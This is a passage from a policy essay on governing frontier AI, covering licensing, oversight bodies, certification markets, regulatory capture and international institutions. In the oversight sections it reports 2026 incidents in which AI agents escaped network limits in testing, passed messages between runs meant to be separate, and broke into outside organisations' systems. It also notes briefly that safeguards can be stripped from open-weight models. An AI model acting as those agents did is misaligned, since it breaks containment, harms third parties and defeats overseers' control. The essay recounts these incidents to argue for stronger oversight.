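of expected harm. This is a low figure for a pandemic and a high one for bad advice or buggy code, which is a good argument for licensing only models that might cause a catastrophe. Bostrom would add the lives that a delayed medical advance could have saved.

Officials may also refuse too many models, because the press will blame them for approving one that kills people, while few people will ever hear about a useful one they refused. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, held up approval of the sedative thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. Congress tightened the drug laws in 1962. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the tighter rules had harmed patients more by keeping new drugs from them than they had helped by keeping out bad ones. Licensing AI models could likewise prevent serious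 harm and keep useful models from people. But refusing a drug harms mainly the patients who needed it, while wrongly approving an AI model could harm people who never used it.

Licensing also favours large companies. A $50 million application would equal 0.1% of the assets of a developer with $50 billion, but 5% of the assets of a rival with $1 billion. Limiting licences to the few companies at the frontier would spare most small firms, and the government could pay for testing the remaining small firms' models. Cheap private audits are a worse solution. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned, in a comment that Hashim quotes, that unless evaluators had to be licensed, they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price.

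### Open weights and foreign developers

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers a computer needs to run it, anyone can keep a copy. Withdrawing the licence would stop further official downloads but leave existing copies working. The Centre for Future Generations notes that researchers have removed a model's safeguards with a few training examples, possibly for as little as $200.

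Regulators therefore have only one real chance to stop an open-weight model, before its release, which justifies a higher standard of proof than for a model the developer can recall. They would need to test it without its safeguards, as an attacker would use it. The 2025 Senate bill explicitly covered open-source release, and Cantwell's framework would set separate standards for open models, partly to give their developers clear guidance. But refusing a release keeps the model from researchers who want to study it and from businesses that can't afford a commercial service. Refusal offers no protection if an equally capable model is already available to download, so officials should assess how much danger the new one adds.

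That model may well come from abroad. The US government can bar a Chinese company from selling a model in the United States, but it can't stop the company from publishing the weights in China. Critics conclude that licensing would slow American developers while leaving Americans exposed to foreign models.

The strength of this objection depends on how far ahead American developers are and at what stage they need permission. Suppose they lead by six months and a review takes one month. If they need permission only to release a model, they can build the next one during the review and keep most of their lead. If they need it to train a model or use it internally, that work has to wait, and several reviews could use up the six months. Intervening at the safest points therefore also does the most to reduce a country's lead. Once a foreign developer has caught up, refusing permission for an American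 model protects people only from that model, and reducing the danger further would require an agreement between governments.

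## Oversight bodies, public and private

Every licence or order to stop a model needs people who can judge the evidence and act on it. In 2026 even OpenAI, a leading developer, struggled to do this with its own models. Between May and July, agents in its internal training and tests got around limits on their network access, passed messages between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and broke into some of Hugging Face's systems. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that engineers noticed unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found four cases in which Claude models had gained access to outside organisations' systems.

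### What an oversight body needs

To catch the problem in May, an outside body would have needed access to the test logs and a legal mandate that covered models still in testing. A regulator responsible only for released products has no clear right to ask about such models. The Chinese business journalist 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

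Access is of little use to an oversight body without expert staff. OpenAI's own engineers saw the traffic and missed its significance, so an inspector who knew less would probably have missed it too. A body that can't afford experts or the computing power to repeat a test has to rely on the developer's reported results.

The oversight body should be independent of both the companies and the government of the day. An inspector who hopes for a job at OpenAI may describe a break-in as a minor fault. A minister who wants the company to build a data centre may ask the inspector to do the same, and a minister who dislikes the company may ask the inspector to exaggerate a fault.

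A body that understood the traffic but had no power to act could only have warned OpenAI. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that different parties now hold the ability to build AI, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it, with nothing to connect them. They want each organisation to name the person who can stop a system, and to publish evidence that somebody has used or tested that power. Regulators could also name such a person and publish such evidence.

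They would also have developers publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check it. If checking takes longer, unchecked systems will pile up however strong the regulator's powers are.

### The EU AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It shares enforcement of the rest of the Act with national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes or a withdrawal, and impose fines.

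The EU AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of the most capable models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. By early September it had written to more than 30 companies (Mills 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*).

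Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Office asked both companies for more information about the break-ins because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

It is unclear whether the Office's mandate covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act applies to models that escape from a test. The Act exempts testing before release, and a developer can invoke that exemption more easily for a model it has never released than for one already on sale.

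The Office is also understaffed. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites a September *New York Times* figure of about 40. If a thorough evaluation takes six people three months, 36 staff who did nothing else could finish 24 a year. If ten developers each released four important models or updates in that time, 16 of the 40 would go unexamined. Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to expand the team to 160 by 2030, according to the Czech site AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). At the same pace, 160 people could evaluate all 40 and still have time to investigate incidents.

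For now the Office relies heavily on what developers report. In a November letter, several campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify those reports. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the signatories want checks on information such as computing power and test results. They also want the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

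Developers don't fund the Office, but it answers to politicians who also want Europe's AI industry to grow. Fears about competitiveness have slowed the Act's implementation, according to the *New York Times*. The Act provides a partial check by letting a panel of independent scientists formally alert the Office to a dangerous model. The Office may still decide to do nothing, but an alert makes it harder to claim that it wasn't warned.

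### The British and American institutes

The UK government set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, originally as the AI Safety Institute, without passing a law. It is part of the science ministry and has tested models with developers' consent. In 2025 it reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It can therefore study models in depth and publish findings, such as its December 2026 report on models becoming harder to monitor. But it can't require developers to hand over a model or fix one.

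The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also started as an AI Safety Institute, under President Biden, and the Trump administration renamed it. It is part of NIST, in the Commerce Department. Like the British institute, it depends on developers' cooperation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for 2026. If an experienced AI engineer costs $500,000 a year, $10 million would pay for 20 and leave nothing for computing power.

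| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | AI Act | No statute of its own | No statute of its own |
| Access to models | Can demand it | With developers' consent | With developers' consent |
| Staff | 36 to 40 in the safety unit | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | Pending bill would cap some expert posts |
| Money | Commission budget | £66 million a year in 2025 | Up to $10 million for 2026 |
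| Place in government | Part of the Commission | Part of a ministry | Part of the Commerce Department |
| Power over a developer | Orders, withdrawal and fines | None | None |

The British institute has more experts than the EU's safety unit but no legal powers. Developers still have reason to cooperate, since its staff may find faults that the developers missed, but they can refuse to show the institute anything they would rather hide.

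On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously to put CAISI into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Representative Jay Obernolte's bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. He called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's limit on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire.

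A statute would stop a future Commerce Secretary from closing the center by order. It wouldn't guarantee funding, because Congress authorises spending in one law and provides the money in another. The bill also wouldn't make the center a regulator. In September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, as Mills reported. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

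### Presidential control after Trump v. Slaughter

Congress has often protected regulators from political pressure by giving them fixed terms and allowing the president to fire them only for misconduct or neglect. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ended most of that protection in *Trump v. Slaughter*, ruling 6–3 that President Trump had lawfully fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, over differences in priorities. The decision overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent (NPR, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026), and is likely to affect about two dozen multi-member agencies (Schonfeld, *Supreme Court strengthens Trump’s firing power at independent agencies*, 2026).

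The ruling doesn't change CAISI's position, because its director already worked under the Commerce Secretary. It matters more for any new bodies Congress might create. If Congress modelled an AI commission on the Federal Trade Commission, a president who disliked its decisions could now remove its members. The Schatz–Warner board might be permanent, but a president could probably remove its members too.

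The Court made an exception for governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, as World Socialist Web Site's *Supreme Court backs Trump purge of regulatory agencies—except for Federal Reserve* (2026) reported. In a 2025 order, the Court had attributed the Federal Reserve's special status to its unusual structure and a history that goes back to the first national banks. Congress would struggle to use that exception for a new AI regulator, which would have no such history.

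The democratic case for the ruling is that voters can remove a president but not a commissioner, and an official whom no elected politician can fire may ignore the public or grow too close to the industry. But AI regulation gives a president unusual opportunities to reward friends and punish critics. The Commerce Department cut off access to two Anthropic models within days of their release in June. An official who doubted the evidence for such an order would now risk being fired for acting on that doubt.

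Congress can still make interference harder to hide. It could require the regulator to publish its reasons, send test results to Congress and the department at the same time, and defend its orders in court. States can also set up their own oversight bodies. The ruling concerns the president's power over federal officials, so a president can't fire the staff of New York's new AI office.

### Regulatory markets

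Some writers would give much of the oversight to private organisations, which can pay higher salaries than governments and change their methods faster. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that governments set the results they want and leave private regulators to work out how to achieve them.

A government might, for example, set a limit on how often a model may give useful help to someone planning a cyberattack. It would then license several private regulators that could show their methods kept models within that limit. Each developer would have to hire one of these regulators and obey its rules, but could switch to a cheaper one. The government would check the results and take away the licence of any regulator whose clients exceeded the limit.

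The plan depends on a measurable result. A government can compare car inspectors by counting road deaths among their clients, but it can't compare AI certifiers by counting the catastrophes their clients cause. There may be none to count, and ten years without one would be little evidence about a risk of one in a thousand.

### Ball's exchange of certification for protection

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adapts the idea by making certification voluntary and offering developers a reward for it. The plan has these steps:

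1. A legislature creates a commission that licenses private certifiers with technical skill and independence from the industry.
2. Each certifier publishes safety and security standards, and developers choose whether to sign up.
3. The certifier audits the whole company once a year, including its internal models and research practices.
4. A certified developer gains a safe harbour, meaning protection from tort claims over harm that users cause by misusing its models.
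5. The developer loses the protection if it breaks the standards or behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.
6. The commission audits the certifiers and can revoke their licences.

If a model escaped from a test and attacked another company, the victim could still sue the developer, so certification would not have protected OpenAI from a suit by Hugging Face. The patient in the hospital case could probably sue too, because nobody misused the agent that shut down the records. But if a criminal used a certified model in an attack that cut off a town's electricity, the town would have no tort claim against the developer.

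Ball defends this by comparing AI to telephones and electricity. Victims of phone fraud can't sue the phone company, and a firm could not survive if it had to pay for every misuse of a technology that everybody uses. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a phone company doesn't normally listen to calls or decide which ones to connect. An AI developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and monitor for people who make them. Ball includes such monitoring in his own list of safeguards and says only the developer can take primary responsibility for it.

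The safe harbour also removes a reason for certified developers to do more than the certifier asks, because they would pay none of the damages from an attack. A developer might skip a $2 million safeguard even if it would prevent $5 million of expected harm.

Ball suggests changes that would reduce this problem. Legislators could limit the full protection to incidents below a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. Above it, certified developers could lose the protection, or courts could presume that they had taken reasonable care but let victims prove otherwise. Either rule would again give the developer in the example a reason to consider the safeguard. The presumption seems the better general rule because it rewards certification without making the certifier's judgment final.

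A federal version would also need a new commission. Ball, writing before *Slaughter*, wanted Congress and the president each to appoint some members, who would serve alongside heads of government agencies. But the Supreme Court held in 1976 that Congress can't appoint officials who exercise significant authority under federal law, and after *Slaughter* the president could fire the other members. Private certifiers would be somewhat further from political control, but a president who controlled their licences could still threaten them.

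California considered a similar exchange in SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. The state attorney general would have approved private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" after examining their plans for reducing risk and their independence from the AI industry. Developers that these organizations certified would have gained a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. California's voters elect the attorney general, so a president could not have replaced the official in charge. The legislature did not pass the bill that year.

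### Who pays the certifier

Ball doesn't specify who would pay the certifiers. If developers choose and pay them, the plan will have the same conflict of interest as the July version of the FRONTIER Act. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage investments likewise chose the credit rating agencies and paid for the ratings, while financial rules allowed buyers to rely on those ratings. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the official US inquiry into the crisis.

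Bad forecasts of house prices caused some of those errors, so the fees weren't the only problem. But the economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, its two larger rivals' ratings rose and predicted defaults less well. This counts against Ball's hope that competition among certifiers would improve their work. Competition helps when customers want accuracy, but a company buying a certificate may only want to pass.

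Companies can also shop among public regulators. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal status so that the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency, would oversee it. The office was funded by fees from the companies it supervised. Congress voted to abolish the office in 2010, after several of those companies failed.

Ball's main safeguard against developers shopping for lenient certifiers is a collective penalty. If a certifier's negligence leads to a disaster, the commission can revoke its licence, and all its clients lose their safe harbour. Suppose a lenient certifier saves a developer $10 million a year, and losing the safe harbour would cost it $200 million. If the developer puts the yearly chance of revocation at 2%, it expects to lose $4 million a year and will still choose the lenient certifier. It would leave only if it put the chance above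 5%. The commission might also hesitate to revoke a licence if doing so would expose half the industry to lawsuits.

To keep certifiers independent, Ball suggests making their staff sell any shares in AI companies, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off their boards, and limiting the proportion of such people on their staff. These rules would help, but they don't address a certifier's need to keep its customers. Aircraft certification had a more direct conflict of interest, because Boeing employees checked much of the company's work for the FAA. In a 2016 company survey that a congressional committee later published, 39% of them reported potential undue pressure.

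Auditors can report more accurately when the companies they audit don't choose or pay them. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

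An AI law could copy this by collecting a levy from all large developers and having a public body assign the certifiers. Developers would lose the freedom to look for a cheaper or more inventive certifier, which is the main attraction of a regulatory market. Certifiers could still compete for assignments based on how many real faults they had found. The experiment's repeat measurements would be harder to copy, since two evaluators can agree and both be misled by the same model's behavior.

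### Capture and early choices

Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, can happen without bribery. A few companies have much to gain from the regulator's decisions and will send lawyers and engineers to every meeting, while most of the public will never hear of those decisions. In frontier AI, these companies also hold most of the evidence and employ most of the experts. A regulator would struggle to understand their models without hiring from them, but if it hired freely, it would employ people with friends, shares and perhaps future jobs at the companies they inspect.

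Public funding, waiting periods before inspectors can join a developer, and published reasons for decisions all reduce the risk that companies will capture the bodies that oversee them. Letting a second body examine the same evidence also reduces it. If both the AI Office and a state regulator can read an evaluator's report, a company has to win over officials at both to suppress it.

A body's original design can also bias it towards the industry. In 1954 Congress made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety. Critics complained for years that the commission put promotion first, but Congress did not separate the two jobs until 1974. Legislators may create a similar conflict if they expect CAISI both to support American AI companies and to test their models for danger.

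Oversight bodies are subject to path dependence, in which early choices limit later ones. In *Foundations for the Future*, Stix (2021) advises founders to settle a body's purpose, geographical reach, staff and equipment with care, because new institutions are difficult to change and governments tend to use existing ones when something unexpected happens. For example, a body created to analyse models will have scientists and computers, but if a crisis turns it into an investigator, it will also need inspectors, lawyers and a legal right to enter buildings.

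Stix's argument supports starting work on oversight bodies before a crisis, while there is time to compare designs, and leaving room to correct them later, because experts disagree about how AI will develop. The AI Act already leaves some room for correction by requiring the Commission to evaluate by August 2028 whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources.

An expiry date, like the nine-year limit that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes, puts more pressure on legislators to reconsider a law than a compulsory review does. But it also lets opponents abolish a regulator by blocking the vote to renew it. A review avoids this by leaving the regulator in place until legislators change it, though they may ignore the findings. Fixed dates can also come too late. The OpenAI break-in raised doubts about the Act's testing exemption two years before the planned review, when the Office's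 new powers had not yet begun. Legislators could require an extra review within, say, 90 days of any serious incident that the regulator lacked the power to investigate.

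## International institutions

A regulator that can investigate every incident in its own country still has little control over a model trained abroad. A developer that dislikes one country's rules can move to another. If it stays and obeys the rules, a foreign rival that doesn't have to follow them may overtake it.

Countries also have less reason to pay for safety when foreigners get most of the benefit. Suppose a safeguard would cost the United States $1 billion and prevent $10 billion of expected harm worldwide. If Americans would suffer 4% of that harm, in line with their share of the world's population, the safeguard would save them only $400 million. A government that considered only its own citizens would skip it, for the same reason a developer neglects harm it won't have to pay for. An agreement can change this, because each country then also gains from the others' precautions.

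Proposals for such agreements mostly borrow from bodies that already exist for climate science, civil aviation, nuclear power and particle physics.

### Agreeing on the science

Governments will struggle to agree on limits if they disagree about what AI can do. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change handles a similar problem by having scientists assess published research and governments approve the summary line by line. For AI, about 30 countries backed the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, after a summit in Britain in November 2023. Bengio also co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025.

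The UN's scientific panel on AI has 40 members. The General Assembly approved them by a large majority over strong American objections, according to The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence*. The panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The resolution that created the panel also set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss AI but don't make binding rules.

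The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the panel's September brief on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. The panel found that stopping those agents did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones, and that a local failure could spread across borders. It did not predict a severe loss of control. It defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. A shared definition like this could supply the one missing from the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

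No country has to act on the panel's findings, and the panel can't demand a company's records. The comparison with climate science is weakest on access to evidence, because climate researchers can take their own measurements, while AI companies hold much of the evidence about their models. The climate panel takes five to seven years to complete each full assessment, which would be far too slow for AI. Short briefs partly solve this, and the one on OpenAI came out about two months after the company's audit.

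In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) complains that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who build it, and expects governments to copy the definition. It would do more damage in a statute, where it can determine who has to obey, than in a scientific report. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* identifies a harder problem, which is that scientists need freedom from political influence, but governments will ignore a panel that takes no account of political realities.

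### Checking how states regulate

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum standards for aviation and audits whether each country's regulator enforces them. ICAO examines the country's laws, inspectors and licensing procedures, while the national regulator oversees the airlines.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) can't ground an aircraft, but countries can refuse to let it land. In 2015 an ICAO audit found serious weaknesses in Thailand's regulator. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and the United States lowered Thailand's safety rating, which stopped those airlines from opening American routes. Thailand made its airlines reapply for their certificates, and ICAO lifted its warning in 2017.

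In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a similar system for civilian AI, called jurisdictional certification. An international organisation would certify countries whose regulators met agreed standards. Certified countries would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and would stop selling those countries advanced chips. This would give developers less reason to move to countries with lax rules. If moving saved a developer $200 million a year in compliance costs but cut it off from $5 billion of foreign sales, the developer would probably stay.

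The threat would work much less well on the United States or China, since few countries could do without their AI or their trade. AI is also harder to keep out than an airliner, because anyone can download an open-weight model. ICAO's auditors know what a competent aviation regulator should check, but nobody has yet written equivalent tests for dangerous AI.

A network of national AI institutes has started on those tests. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network dates from 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In July 2026, it finished its first guidance on evaluating AI. It doesn't audit its members, and China is not a member.

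### Verifying limits

If countries agreed to limit the training of powerful AI models, each would want proof that the others were complying. The usual precedent for such checks is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). States declare their nuclear material, and inspectors count it, seal containers, install cameras and take samples. They aim to notice in time if enough material for a bomb goes missing. The agency sets that amount at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

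For AI, states would declare their large data centres, and inspectors would count the advanced chips in them and examine records of what the chips had computed. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity.

The amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays roughly constant, but the number of chips needed for a dangerous model keeps falling. Suppose one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would take

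10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 32,000 chips.

If better methods cut the computing power needed by two-thirds each year, training the same model would take about 1,200 chips after three years. Inspectors would have to search ever smaller buildings or accept that they would miss some. They would also have to distinguish forbidden training from ordinary use of a model on the same chips. Thieves can also copy a finished model, which they cannot do with plutonium.

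The IAEA also failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme until after the 1991 Gulf War, because its inspectors had mostly visited sites that Iraq declared. When the agency finds a breach, it reports the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The United States and China can each veto those sanctions, so the Council could not punish either of the countries that matter most for AI. Each would have to rely on the other complying for fear of what would happen if the agreement collapsed.

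### Joint research

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, pools money for research and does not inspect anyone. Its member states pay roughly in proportion to their national income for accelerators that few of them could afford alone, and their scientists share the results. A similar laboratory for AI could study how to control powerful models, or build AGI itself to give companies and countries less reason to race. Members that stopped paying would lose their say in the laboratory and their access to it.

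CERN's founding treaty bars it from military work and requires it to publish its results. Its members can accept this because discovering a new particle gives no country a military or commercial advantage. AGI could give a country both, so members of a joint AGI laboratory would have reason to withhold their best ideas, and publishing a dangerous model would defeat the laboratory's purpose. Cost is another difficulty. CERN spends well over a billion Swiss francs a year, while the FRONTIER Act's category for the largest developers starts at $10 billion of spending over three years.

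A laboratory limited to safety research avoids most of these problems. Members would gain from publishing a better way to detect deception in models, and their companies could go on competing. But such a laboratory would do nothing to stop the race unless governments also agreed to restrain development elsewhere.

### The United States and China

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The meeting was a mismatch, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says the Geneva channel lapsed when the US administration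 changed.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart talks on AI, the Washington Examiner reported (*US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). The first session took place that September as part of trade negotiations, according to the Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington the same month, the two leaders agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives China's account). The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but it uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

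If an American company's agent escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese electricity company, a warning through the channel could keep China from mistaking it for a deliberate attack. But neither government has explained publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A government that expected blame or retaliation might delay its warning until it was too late to help.

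US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. His remarks, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), did not mention any way of checking compliance. A military could meet that condition by having a human approve whatever the software recommends.

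The US and Chinese governments still disagree about AI rules. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips that same week. China also proposed its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in 2025, and China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) reported that an agreement on a global organisation was signed the following July.

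### Proposals for AGI itself

In *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023), the Millennium Project, a think tank that studies the future, collected answers from 55 experts to 22 questions about how the world should govern AGI. The experts were from the United States, China, Russia, the EU, Britain and Canada. The think tank interviewed some of them, received written answers from others and took the remaining answers from online statements.

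It used these answers to design a larger survey, published in April 2024 as *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence*. The survey was a "real-time Delphi", in which people can read one another's comments and revise their own answers until the deadline. Between 15 November and 31 December 2023, 338 people from 65 countries signed in and 229 answered at least one question. They rated 41 possible requirements and five global models.

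Much of the survey concerned a plan close to jurisdictional certification, in which national governments would license AGI developers and a UN agency would certify the licensing procedures. Respondents strongly favoured ways to switch AGI off, and 75% gave 9 or 10 out of 10 to preventing an AGI from disabling its off switch or blocking human intervention. Only 47% rated unannounced inspections that highly, and 40% did so for a UN right to examine AGI code at random. Learning from the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons received a 9 or 10 from just 28%, but the report lists it first among its recommendations for the UN.

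| Global model | Rated highly or very highly effective |
|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies and others, assisted by narrow AI systems | 51% |
| A UN AGI agency that shares work with existing UN and trade bodies | 47% |
| Decentralised AGI that nobody owns | 45% |
| The most powerful chips in a few internationally supervised centres, with equal access for treaty members | 42% |
| A UN agency with separate divisions for AGI and other AI | 41% |

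These percentages don't measure what AI experts in general believe. The Millennium Project recruited participants through its own branches and contacts, and people who doubted that AGI was coming had little reason to take part. It also asked several questions about how to design a UN agency before asking whether one would work. Even a random sample of 229 would give each figure a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points, so the order of the five models means little.

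A survey like this is better at collecting ideas and objections. One participant warned that an attacker could misuse an automatic off switch, and another doubted that a UN agency could enforce anything in sovereign countries. The lukewarm ratings are also informative, because the participants were interested enough in governing AGI to spend time on the survey, yet barely half expected even the most popular model to be effective.

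A second proposal came from a panel convened by the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly. *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025) explains that the council, founded in 1992, consists of the Assembly's former presidents. In May 2025 the panel recommended an observatory to watch for AGI, an international certification system, a UN convention and a study of whether to create a UN AGI agency. Former presidents can't commit the Assembly to anything, although NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* presented the report as a warning from the United Nations. The report also doesn't independently confirm the survey, because Jerome Glenn, who heads the Millennium Project, chaired the panel.

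### How long such bodies take to build

People who want to start now often say that international bodies take a decade or more to build. The record is more mixed:

| Body or treaty | Start | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Action Task Force, against money laundering | Founded July 1989 | First standards, April 1990 | 9 months |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Recommended September 2024 | First report, July 2026 | Under 2 years |
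| ICAO | Founding conference, November 1944 | Permanent body, April 1947 | About 2½ years |
| US–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles | Talks, November 1981 | Inspections, July 1988 | Under 7 years |
| CERN | Proposed December 1949 | First accelerator, 1957 | About 8 years |
| IAEA | Proposed December 1953 | First inspections, about 1962 | 8 to 9 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Negotiations, 1980 | Inspections, 1997 | 17 years |

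A decade is therefore too pessimistic for a body that writes standards or reports on science, though the time taken depends on the starting point. *Governing AI for Humanity*, by the UN's AI Advisory Body, reports that the UN panel grew out of an advisory body that the Secretary-General proposed in 2020 and formed only in October 2023. Counting from 2020, the panel's first report took about six years.

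Inspections take longer, and the first ones may not cover much. The IAEA's early inspectors visited only a few sites, and thorough inspections of whole countries came only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. ICAO didn't begin compulsory audits of its members until 1999. If AGI arrives by 2030, which Shah and colleagues think is plausible, even the seven years the missile treaty took would be too long. But that treaty's inspectors started work within seven months of its signing. Governments could shorten the wait by testing ways to count chips and check computing records before they agree on any limit.

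### Whether a treaty is possible, and whom it would serve

The American position is the most obvious obstacle to a treaty. An administration that objected to a scientific panel is unlikely to admit foreign inspectors to its data centres. China might also refuse, because inspectors could obtain commercial and military secrets. Some participants in the Millennium Project's survey pointed out that the UN had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons or enforce promises on greenhouse gases.

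These are good reasons to doubt that a treaty will come soon, but American and Soviet leaders also distrusted each other, and they still let inspectors count their missiles because each side feared the other's missiles more than the inspections. A serious AI accident might likewise make governments fear AI more than inspections, and treaty drafts and inspection methods prepared and tested in advance would then be valuable. An agreement could also begin with just the United States and China, which would cover most frontier developers, although others that stayed outside it could catch up later.

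The objection that a treaty would entrench the leading powers is harder to answer. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states and requires its other members to give up nuclear weapons. The five promised to negotiate towards disarmament, but more than fifty years later they all still have nuclear weapons. A similar AI treaty would let the United States and China keep their best models and forbid everyone else from building equivalents. Other countries would lose more than they did by giving up nuclear weapons, because AGI could also produce medicines and economic growth.

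How unfair the treaty would be depends on its terms. If only existing developers could get permission to train large models, their lead would become permanent. If the leaders were also held to a limit, latecomers could catch up to that limit. The survey's proposal for supervised computing centres goes further by giving every treaty member equal access rights, but it would require the two leading countries to give up an advantage that both are spending heavily to keep.
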